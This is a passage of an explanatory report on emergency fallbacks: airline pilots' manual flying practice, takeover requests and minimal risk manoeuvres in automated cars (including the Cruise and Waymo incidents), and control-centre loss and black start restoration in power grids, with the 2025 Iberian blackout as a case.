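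An earlier study gave a less favourable picture of basic flying. Thirty US airline pilots flew a takeoff, an instrument approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach and an engine failure. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they had no briefing beforehand and no flight director, automatic thrust or map. On a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns. Four fifths had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Holding, an oval course around a fixed point, requires a lot of position tracking, so its low score fits the later findings. The takeoff score fits less well with the idea that hand-eye skills last, although an examiner's grade is a stricter test than staying within 10 knots.

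*Flying the Needles* (2016) compared long-haul and short-haul pilots because long-haul crews make only a few flights a month. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped by route length and by rank (captain or first officer). Each flew one approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is consistent with the 747 study, which could easily have missed a modest loss of precision because it counted only large deviations in a small group. The researchers could not randomly assign pilots to long or short routes, so differences in aircraft type or career path may explain part of the gap.

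Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a presentation by Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant who surveyed about two dozen airlines with an FAA scientist. Thirty percent of the airlines admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual skills. Separate data from one airline outside Europe showed that 25 to 30% of its pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Advani also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, the degraded mode without protections. The survey relies on training managers' own accounts, some of which Advani doubted. The results suggest that many airlines have still not measured their pilots' manual skills, though "crisis" is too strong a word for these findings.

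### Practice in service or in the simulator

Hand flying with passengers on board has drawbacks. Automation is usually more precise and leaves the crew more time to watch for other traffic. The 747 pilots made more speed errors without the autopilot, although chance could explain the difference on arrival. Some airspace procedures also require the autopilot. An airline can therefore reasonably question whether it should accept extra risk on thousands of ordinary flights to prepare for a failure that few of its pilots will ever meet and that they can practise safely in a simulator.

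Simulators are the better place to practise for rare and dangerous events, because airlines cannot safely create failures such as blocked airspeed probes on passenger flights. However, pilots know when they are in a simulator. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. The 2016 audit cites a NASA experiment in which responses that pilots had learned in predictable training scenarios did not carry over well to less predictable ones. Advani adds that simulators are forgiving and cannot easily reproduce real traffic, fatigue or surprise. Airlines can make training less predictable by varying the scenarios, but fatigue and real consequences are harder to add.

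Flying by hand in service isn't always useful practice either. A pilot who follows the flight director's cues moves the controls, but the computer still determines where to go. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. To practise the mental work, the pilot has to turn off the cues as well, or at least predict the computer's next step.

Fear of blame also limits practice. Airlines use flight data monitoring to detect deviations, and according to a comment in Advani's survey of training managers and chief pilots, pilots hold back from manual flying for fear of being flagged. A 2024 ICAO safety advisory also describes many pilots as reluctant or unable to practise. EASA wants airlines to use the same monitoring to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of manual flying, but this will work only if pilots are not punished for small errors.

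On present evidence, it is sensible for pilots to practice handling failures in simulators and to practice ordinary flying without cues on quiet flights in good weather. How much of each a pilot needs is unknown, so the FAA is right to be cautious about quotas.

### A trial that could settle the question

An airline could randomly assign its pilots to three groups. One would keep the usual programme, another would get extra simulator sessions, and the third would fly suitable arrivals by hand without the flight director. After a year, every pilot would face an unannounced instrument failure in a simulator, scored by assessors who did not know which group the pilot was in. The assessors would need to grade consistently, which a paper to ICAO's 42nd Assembly requests for pilot training in general. They could also examine how pilots move the stick, as *Stirring the Pot* does, since two pilots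 may hold the same path with very different effort.

In the 747 study, 75% of pilots left their altitude when the altimeter lagged. If extra practice reduced that to 50%, the trial would need about 58 pilots per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If one kind of practice reduced it to 50% and the other to 40%, detecting the difference between them would take nearly 400 pilots per group, which only a large airline or several airlines together could provide.

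The trial would also have to measure any added risk from practising in service. Flight data could show whether the third group had more speed deviations, unstable approaches or hard landings than the others, and how many minutes each pilot actually flew by hand. Accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome. If the third group handled the failure no better than the simulator group and had more deviations in service, airlines would have good reason to keep the practice in the simulator.

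## Takeover requests and minimal risk manoeuvres in automated cars

A takeover request, called a "transition demand" in United Nations rules, is an automated car's instruction to the driver to resume driving. The driver may be watching a film and has probably never practised a takeover, whereas an airline pilot who takes over from automation is already in the seat, has trained for the task and usually has a colleague alongside. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in a stable, low-risk stop.

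### From the request to a standstill

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies, in seconds, the timing of the handover from car to driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists later supplements, which deal mostly with other matters, such as electromagnetic interference and where cars may change lanes.

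If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects roadworks it cannot handle, it must issue a takeover request at once.

| Time after the request | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car gives a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, shuts off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning escalates and includes a vibration or a similar physical signal |
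| 10 seconds at the earliest | The minimal risk manoeuvre starts, with hazard lights |
| About 13 seconds | The car may start changing lanes to reach a better stopping place, or sooner in some circumstances |
| About 19 seconds | The car comes to rest |

The last figure assumes that the car keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally aim for during the manoeuvre. It travels 361 metres before braking and 163 metres while braking, or 524 metres in total. At 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 200 metres.

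For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand. At 130 km/h, roadworks that come into view 200 metres ahead leave too little room for the full sequence. The car must then respond without the driver, and the regulation requires it to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any operating speed. If a collision is imminent, it may brake as hard as it can.

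An automated car must wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before starting an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre, and the manufacturer may set a longer wait. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after no more than 15 seconds it issues a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could therefore travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre starts, which is about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The car is driving itself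 during this time, so the delay matters mainly if something happens that it cannot manage.

### What counts as taking over

A driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, which must be protected against accidental use. While holding the wheel, the driver can also end automated driving by steering firmly enough, braking or accelerating. Once the car has issued a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check should prevent a sleeping driver from taking control when an arm drops onto the wheel.

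Pressing only the brake pedal slows the car and triggers a takeover request, but the system keeps steering. This is sensible because the driver may not have a hand on the wheel.

According to the introduction to the regulation, the driver can override the system at any time, but later paragraphs contain exceptions. The car may reduce or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay the handover until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. These restrictions are somewhat like the hard limits on pilot inputs in an Airbus in normal law.

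If nobody takes over, the car must stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be a hard shoulder or the car's own lane. The system then switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car cannot move away without manual input.

### Why a mean is the wrong basis for a limit

Ten seconds looks generous compared with the average takeover times in published studies. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 such averages from 129 studies. They centred on about 2.7 seconds and ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Individual times varied more where the average was longer.

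Many takeover experiments give drivers only a few seconds to avoid a crash, which makes them hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 people take over at their own pace on a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do, with a range from 2.0 to 25.7 seconds. When they were reading, the median was about 6.1 seconds, with a range from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds.

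To see how this spread affects a time limit, suppose drivers' takeover times follow the same type of curve as the reactor crews' response times, with a median of 6 seconds and a σ of 0.5. The slow drivers raise the mean to 6.8 seconds.

| Time allowed | Drivers who have not yet taken over |
|---|---|
| 6.8 seconds (the mean) | 40% |
| 10 seconds | 15% |
| 13.7 seconds | 5% |
| 20 seconds | 0.8% |

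If the time limit were set at the mean takeover time, two drivers in five would miss it. Under Regulation 157, the car stops if the driver is late, so a late response does not necessarily cause a crash, but it could lead to many stops. If a country's cars issued 100,000 requests a day, a 10-second limit would produce about 15,000 stops a day on fast roads, and a 20-second limit about 800. The real figures would probably be lower, since the regulation's warnings escalate and Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to rush. The drawback of the longer limit is that a car at 130 km/h travels another 361 metres in the extra 10 seconds.

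Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking hold of the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. A check of hands and gaze cannot detect whether they have steadied it. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's About Time!*, compared requests on a test track that came 9 and 18 seconds before a possible collision, and found that the earlier request allowed safer responses. Ten seconds is therefore a defensible time to wait before starting to stop the car, but a poor estimate of how long the driver needs to regain full control.

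### When there is no driver to ask

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody to receive a takeover request, so its automated response to a fault has to succeed by itself. This usually requires backup steering, brakes, power and computing, and often a simpler fallback controller. The car also needs a way to move again afterwards, since no driver will restart it.

Companies use remote assistance for situations that the car cannot resolve. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, defines this as guidance from a person elsewhere who does not directly control the vehicle. The assistant might confirm that the car may pass a parked lorry, and the car then plans its own path. Driving the car remotely would be harder because of video delay. At 50 km/h, a delay of half a second puts the car about 7 metres ahead of where the operator sees it.

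The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The first version, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The other version has no direct legal effect. Each country decides which parts to incorporate, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

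AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that both versions separate features that rely on a "fallback user" from those that do not. If the fallback user fails to respond, or there is none, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition". The new rules are much less specific than Regulation 157 about what that involves. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that they specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Its examples include stopping in lane, pulling onto the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

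According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance limits. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. This approach suits vehicles that differ too much for one set of timings, and a 10-second rule would mean little in a vehicle without a driver. But inspectors have less to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that nobody can yet measure the required standard of a "competent and careful human driver". Its members have an interest in narrower duties, but the criticism is fair.

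### European, British and Californian rules

Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has governed fully automated vehicles in the European Union since 2022. It originally covered automated parking and vehicles that serve a set area or route, and limited approvals to small series. The British framework rests on the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to implement fully in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a person who is not driving but could take over is the "user-in-charge". This person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself until the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new UN rules to help prepare for deployment in Britain.

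The United States has no federal approval scheme for automated driving, which leaves much of the regulation to the states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services.

| Rules | If the car cannot continue | Remote assistance | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | A fallback user takes over, or the car reaches a mitigated risk condition | A person may help with decisions while the system keeps driving | Safety case, audits, simulation, track and road tests |
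| EU 2022/1426 | The car stops in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² | An operator may intervene but may not drive | Audits, review of the safety evidence and physical tests |
| British Act of 2024 | The car deals safely with a user-in-charge who does not respond; a licensed operator oversees cars that have none | The Act leaves details to licensing regulations | Authorisation, based on the safety of careful and competent drivers |
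| California | A driverless car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition | The company must maintain a link to a remote operator | Company tests, with separate permits for each stage |

China is writing its own regulation. Its representative told UN delegates that the regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

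None of these authorities could rely on test driving alone, so simulation and audits are unavoidable. The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. As with software failure rates, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this target requires about three times that many hours without a death. That is 30 million hours, or 1.5 billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h.

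### The Cruise vehicle that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then moved off to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to about 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of the traffic lane so that other vehicles would not hit it. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera, but the software did not track her. The car stopped for good only after the software interpreted a slipping rear wheel as a fault.

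In this case, the lowest-risk action after the first stop was to remain stationary. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, and a car that stays in a live lane can cause another crash. But here the manoeuvre reduced risk only if the software had correctly identified what the car had hit and located that person, and the collision was the kind of event that its perception had failed to handle.

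California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and the company's failure to fully disclose the dragging. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay stopped after certain collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The draft global regulation contained a similar rule, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes as requiring a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. Waiting is still the better default when the software cannot tell whether somebody is under the car, although a car stopped for an hour on a dark road is also a hazard. The company can reduce that hazard by having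 a person inspect the camera images quickly.

### Waymo's cars at dead traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at junctions long enough to worsen the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

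Each of these cars was behaving cautiously, and one car waiting for advice would hardly have mattered. The problem arose because the power cut left hundreds of cars, all running the same software, waiting for advice from the same group of people.

A simple model with invented figures shows how a shortage of assistants can leave half a fleet waiting. Suppose 300 robotaxis each reach a dead signal after every 3 minutes of driving and request help at one in five. Five assistants who spend half a minute on each request can answer 10 a minute. When all 300 cars are moving, they make 20 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It grows until only 150 cars are moving, at which point requests fall to the 10 a minute that the assistants can answer. The other 150 cars wait at junctions for about 15 minutes each. Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would remove most of the queue.

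The effect on other traffic depends on where the cars stop. Suppose a two-lane street carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and a halted car leaves room for only 800. The queue grows by 200 vehicles an hour and fills both lanes of a 150-metre block in about 13 minutes. It then reaches the junction behind and begins to block the cross street, where it may hold up buses, fire engines and other robotaxis. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) acknowledges that stopping in lane is sometimes the preferred or only option in heavy, slow-moving traffic. But the risk to a city rises with the number of cars that stop in lane at the same time.

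Waymo responded by giving its software information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dead signals more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. The software change reduces the load on the assistants, but it also removes a human check in an unusual situation, so the company has to be confident that the cars judge those junctions well. California's Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the stoppages. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, allows emergency officials to send a company an electronic boundary around an area. From July 2026, the company must respond within two minutes by directing its fleet to leave or avoid that area, although this will not help much if the cars are already stuck.

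The UN rules were written for individual vehicles. They prohibit unreasonable disruption of traffic, but a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that ordinary waiting at a junction is acceptable, and for the first minute or so each stranded Waymo could have been described as doing that. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE pointed out that a manufacturer need not report a car that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, so a regulator could miss a pattern of badly placed stops until it blocked a city. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the working group has asked for a mandate to draft at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029, so the rules may change further.

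Fleets may grow much faster than that. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites the International Energy Agency's count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, and its forecast of 700,000 to three million in 40 to 80 major cities by 2035. Even the low forecast, spread over 80 cities, gives 8,750 cars per city. Under the model above, a citywide power cut would then require about 290 assistants answering requests at once. A company is unlikely to keep that many people on standby for a rare event, so it would have to make the cars less dependent on assistants or get them off the road before a queue of requests forms.

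## Loss of control centres and restart after blackout in power grids

If a power company loses its control centre while the grid keeps running, its staff have to manage the grid with fewer tools. If the grid itself blacks out, they have to restart power stations, most of which need electricity from the grid to start. In the worst case, a company would face both problems at once.

### What the control centre does

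Every few seconds, instruments in substations and power stations send readings of voltage, power flow and breaker position to the control centre. The same system, called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), carries commands back, so an operator can open a breaker 200 kilometres away.

In the control centre, a state estimation program combines these readings with a model of the network to work out the most likely flow on every line. If one meter shows 200 megawatts entering a line and another shows 198 leaving it, but a third reading implies 250, the program can discard the third. Contingency analysis then calculates what would overload if any single line or generator failed next. Automatic generation control corrects imbalances between supply and demand. If an area exports 100 megawatts less than scheduled, and a slightly low frequency requires another 10, the program instructs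 power stations to produce 110 more.

If all this software stops, the grid does not black out immediately. Each large generator has a governor, a local controller that admits more water, steam or fuel when the frequency drops, and relays in the substations still disconnect faulty lines. But governors limit the drop without restoring normal frequency, and nobody can see overloads coming. Operators therefore telephone the power stations to set their output. Field staff drive to substations, report meter readings by phone and switch breakers by hand, while someone in the control room marks each change on a paper diagram.

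### Moving to a backup centre

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *EOP-008-2* requires grid companies to have a plan for switching to backup functions if they lose a control centre. These functions include tools for monitoring the grid, data links, voice communication, power supplies and security. The switch may take no more than two hours, and the plan must describe what staff will do during that time.

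A control centre's main and backup functions must not depend on each other. Two control rooms that receive all their data through the same computer hall would break this rule. Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grids of several companies, need a second control centre, but other grid companies may contract for the backup functions instead.

Companies must test the plan every year. The current standard keeps the test from NERC's *EOP-008-1*, which measures how long the switch to the backup centre takes and requires at least two continuous hours of operation there. Two hours is long enough to discover a missing password or a dead data link, but too short to show problems at a change of shift or when the backup generator runs low on fuel. A real outage could last long enough for these problems to occur, since a fire could put the main centre out of use for months.

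### Starting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A black start therefore begins with a unit that can start itself, such as a hydro plant that opens its gates on battery power, or a gas turbine with a diesel generator to turn it.

1. Operators open breakers across the dead area, so that the returning voltage reaches only the equipment they choose.
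2. The self-starting unit runs up to speed and energises its own substation.
3. Operators energise a route to a second power station, known as the cranking path.
4. They connect a few customers along the way, because the first unit needs a steady load.
5. The second station starts its pumps and fans, then its generator, and joins the first. Together they form an island, a small grid with its own frequency.
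6. Operators connect more customers and generators, and join the island to others or to a neighbouring grid that still has power.

Unloaded lines can cause trouble in step 3 because they produce reactive power, which does no useful work but raises the voltage. A typical 400-kilovolt overhead line produces about 65 megavars (the unit of reactive power) per 100 kilometres. A 100-megawatt hydro unit might be able to absorb 35 megavars, so the voltage would climb until protection equipment disconnected the line. The same length at 220 kilovolts produces only about 13 megavars. Operators can start with lower-voltage lines, or first switch in a shunt reactor, a coil that absorbs reactive power.

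### Why load returns in blocks

A turbine takes time to raise its output. Until it catches up with a new load, the missing energy comes from the spinning rotor, which slows down, and the frequency falls with it. If the turbine raises its output at a steady rate, the fall is roughly:

drop = f × P² ÷ (4 × E × r)

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the block of load, E is the energy stored in the rotor and r is the rate at which the turbine can add power. For example, operators might want to reconnect 40 megawatts of load to a single 50-hertz unit that stores 400 megajoules and can add 5 megawatts a second.

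| Size of each block | Lowest frequency | Blocks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 49.8 Hz | 8 |
| 10 MW | 49.4 Hz | 4 |
| 20 MW | 47.5 Hz | 2 |

Doubling the size of a load block quadruples the drop in frequency. European generators are generally allowed to disconnect below 47.5 hertz, so connecting a block slightly larger than 20 megawatts could shut down the unit and end the black start. Operators also wait between blocks for the frequency to recover.

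Operators have to guess how much power each block of load will draw when they reconnect it. After several hours without power, a district's refrigerators, heaters and pumps all start together, and a district that normally uses 10 megawatts might briefly take 20. An operator who expected the frequency to dip to 49.4 hertz would then see it fall to 47.5.

Before two islands are joined, the frequency, voltage and phase (the point each side has reached in its cycle) must nearly match on both sides of the open breaker. If one island runs at 50.1 hertz and the other at 50.0, their phases coincide once every 10 seconds, and the breaker has to close near that moment. Closing it at the wrong time can damage generator shafts and black out both islands.

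### Plans, tests and drills

Two more NERC standards cover restoration. *EOP-005-3* applies mainly to the companies that operate transmission lines, and *EOP-006-3* to the reliability coordinators. FERC approved both, along with the current control-centre standard, in *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018), and still listed all three as approved in a 2025 filing.

A company's restoration plan must identify the cranking paths, the acceptable limits for voltage and frequency, and the loads needed to steady the generators. The previous version, NERC's *EOP-005-2* (2009), already included these items. The coordinator's plan covers the work that crosses company boundaries and prioritises restoring the interconnection, the large synchronised grid to which the companies belong.

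In the European Union, Commission Regulation 2017/2196, the network code on emergency and restoration, combines these subjects in one law.

| Subject | NERC standards | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the backup control room | Within 2 hours | Within 3 hours |
| Test of the switch | Every year, with at least 2 hours on the backup | Every year |
| Backup power for control rooms | Required, with no set duration | At least 24 hours |
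| Test of each black start unit | At least every 3 calendar years | At least every 3 years |
| Check of the restoration plan | At least every 5 years | At least every 5 years |
| Training | Control-room operators every year; 2 hours every 2 calendar years for black start plant staff and for field staff with special restoration tasks | Under a separate EU regulation |
| Drills | Two a year for each coordinator, which must invite each company and plant in the plan at least once every 2 calendar years | Under a separate EU regulation |

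The American rules are stricter about the switch to a backup and set minimum hours for some training, while the European code is stricter about how long systems must keep running. It also requires 24 hours of backup power for the voice links needed for restoration and for the substations identified as essential in the plan.

NERC requires a company to verify its restoration plan every five years, for which it may use a real event, tests or computer simulations. A simulation can show whether a hydro unit could absorb the reactive power of its cranking path, but it will not reveal a flat battery in the starter.

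### Restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also erased workstations and corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so operators could not reclose the breakers from the control room. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The companies worked without full remote control for a long time afterwards.

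The Ukrainian crews had a big advantage because the transmission grid behind the substations was still live, so they did not need to perform a black start. FERC (2017) examined the harder case, a widespread blackout in which SCADA and the programs that depend on it are also unavailable. FERC carried out the study with NERC and its regional bodies, following a recommendation in FERC (2016), an earlier review of restoration plans.

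The 2017 study covered eight volunteer organisations, chosen partly because the study team considered them competent and because they had been through blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters. The team read their plans, visited them and asked how they would cope with various losses of data and control. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly. Their black start units did not need SCADA to start, and specially trained staff could join islands at the substations.

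That is encouraging, but it was not tested in an actual grid restoration, and the eight capable volunteers were probably better prepared than the industry as a whole. Most of them had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration training.

Staff would have much more work. Those in the control room would track the state of the grid with coloured pins on maps and enter each island's load and spare generating capacity in a spreadsheet. Satellite phones would help, but participants worried about limited bandwidth and the delay on the line. One participant had arranged helicopters in case roads were impassable. Field staff would work shifts of 12 to 16 hours in substations that often have a cot or two but no food, water or toilet.

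Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight participants thought full restoration might take more than a day, even with SCADA. Some had therefore installed generators at the substations on their cranking paths. These generators depend on fuel deliveries, and one participant pointed out that both the pumps that fill the delivery trucks and the trucks' garage doors need electricity.

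State estimation turned out to matter little early in a restart, because it analyses energised networks and little of the grid is energised yet. It becomes more useful as islands grow and join. Without it, some participants would keep the islands separate for longer, particularly if a cyberattack had disabled SCADA and nobody knew whether the attackers still had access. This is a sensible degraded mode because a second attack would then black out one island instead of the whole region, although areas would have less backup from each other.

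FERC made five recommendations for all organisations responsible for restoration:

- check that backup voice systems can handle much heavier use
- plan for the extra staff, including their transport, food and shelter
- provide backup power that outlasts the batteries at critical substations
- prepare analysis tools that work without live data
- practise restoration without SCADA

Exercises, the last of the five, deserve priority because they would expose weaknesses in the other four. The few participants that had run them found that field staff might need security escorts and that their forms for recording meter readings needed improving.

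### Whether the black start units will start

Black start units can have latent failures too. If a unit develops a hidden fault once in 15 years on average and the owner tests it every three years, the chance that it fails when needed is about 10%, by the formula for a single safety channel, λT ÷ 2. Testing every year would cut this to about 3%. With three-yearly tests, two independent units would both fail about 1% of the time, which is a good reason to plan more than one cranking path.

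In 2018 FERC and NERC reported on the availability of black start units at a sample of American grid organisations. Some had lost units to retirement, but all had verified that they still had enough. Some had gone beyond the usual test and used a black start unit to start the next power station, which taught them useful things about their equipment.

In February 2021, extreme cold brought the Texas grid within minutes of collapse. More than half of its 28 black start units had outages or other trouble at some point during the storm. Many black start units burn natural gas, and the cold also disrupted the gas supply. Some gas compressors run on electricity, so a blackout can cut off the fuel needed to end it. The number of units in a restoration plan gives little indication of the risk that cold or a fuel shortage will disable many of them at once, and a test on a mild day would not reveal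 it. FERC and NERC returned to the subject in 2023 with a study of Texas that paid particular attention to fuel.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, summarises the final report by a panel of 49 experts. In Spain, rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900.

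*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Spain first drew power from the live grids of France and Morocco, and added black starts of its own. Portugal borders only Spain, which was also blacked out, so it had to begin with two black start plants. The main steps below come from ENTSO-E (2025) and a June 2025 report by the Spanish government.

| Time | Step |
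|---|---|
| 12:44 | France energises a first line into Spain |
| 13:04 | Morocco energises its link with Spain |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro plants begin black starts |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power for their auxiliary equipment |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Spanish operators join their main islands |
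| 18:36 | Spain energises a first line into Portugal |
| 23:32 | 21 thermal units are running in Spain, and about half of demand is back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

Portugal's transmission grid took just under 12 hours to restore and Spain's about 15 and a half. Some customers waited longer. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00 the next day, after 18 and a half hours. The government did not count restoration as complete until 14:36 that day, 26 hours after the collapse. Published totals differ partly because they measure different things. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), for example, says the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

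Portugal's two black start plants were the Castelo de Bode hydro station, which succeeded first, and the gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro. Without them, Portugal would have had to wait until 18:36 for the line from Spain. In Spain, eight black start islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, lists failed black starts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring ones.

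The Spanish government found that several plants required to start without external power could not provide this service stably and joined the system only after receiving voltage from outside. It redacted the plants' names in the public version of its report, so outsiders can compare regions but cannot hold particular owners to account.

Besides the difficulty of starting the units, islands became unstable because operators could not control the renewable generation inside them. Rooftop solar panels can reconnect by themselves when the voltage returns, so a street that operators add as load may start supplying power instead. The expert panel wants clear rules on when rooftop solar may reconnect.

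Remote control of the transmission grid worked well enough during the restoration to allow more than 7,000 switching operations (Red Eléctrica, 2026). If SCADA had been lost and each operation had required a three-minute phone call, the calls would have taken 350 hours, or 17.5 hours for 20 operators working without a break, not counting travel. Some Spanish distribution companies could not operate several substations remotely even after the voltage had returned, and had to send crews. Voice links also failed at distribution companies and power stations.

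The panel recommends realistic tests of black starts and island operation at least every three years. According to Digital Substation, the panel also wants a test after any significant change to a unit's voltage regulator or protection equipment. The EU code already sets the three-year interval, but its test only has to show that a unit can start without outside power within a set time. The new tests would also vary how the generator runs and include loads such as hydro pumps or batteries. This is the right change, because several Spanish plants failed to provide a stable supply, and a unit can pass a starting test without providing one.

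The panel also recommends that transmission operators, distribution companies and important grid users train together at least every three years. It asks for voice communication and telemetry that can run for 24 hours without public telephone networks. The code already required 24 hours of backup power for voice links, but links that rely on a public network still fail if that network is down. All these recommendations are voluntary, so national regulators would have to make them mandatory and check the results.

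## How stops and fallbacks are tested, bypassed and neglected

When Spain's grid went down in April 2025, some of its black start plants worked and others did not, and grid operators had not known beforehand which would work. There seems to be no general success rate for stops, overrides and fallbacks. Surveys of machine safeguards, investigations of particular accidents and a few long test records suggest that they are usually reliable when people test them often and realistically, and much less reliable when they slow daily work or nobody has fully tested them since they were installed.

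Emergency stops and fallbacks become less reliable in several ways. Owners skip tests or run shallow ones, and workers bypass a device and leave the bypass in place. Engineers modify equipment in ways that disconnect the fallback. Spare parts and know-how disappear, and drills omit the difficult steps.

### Safeguards that workers defeat

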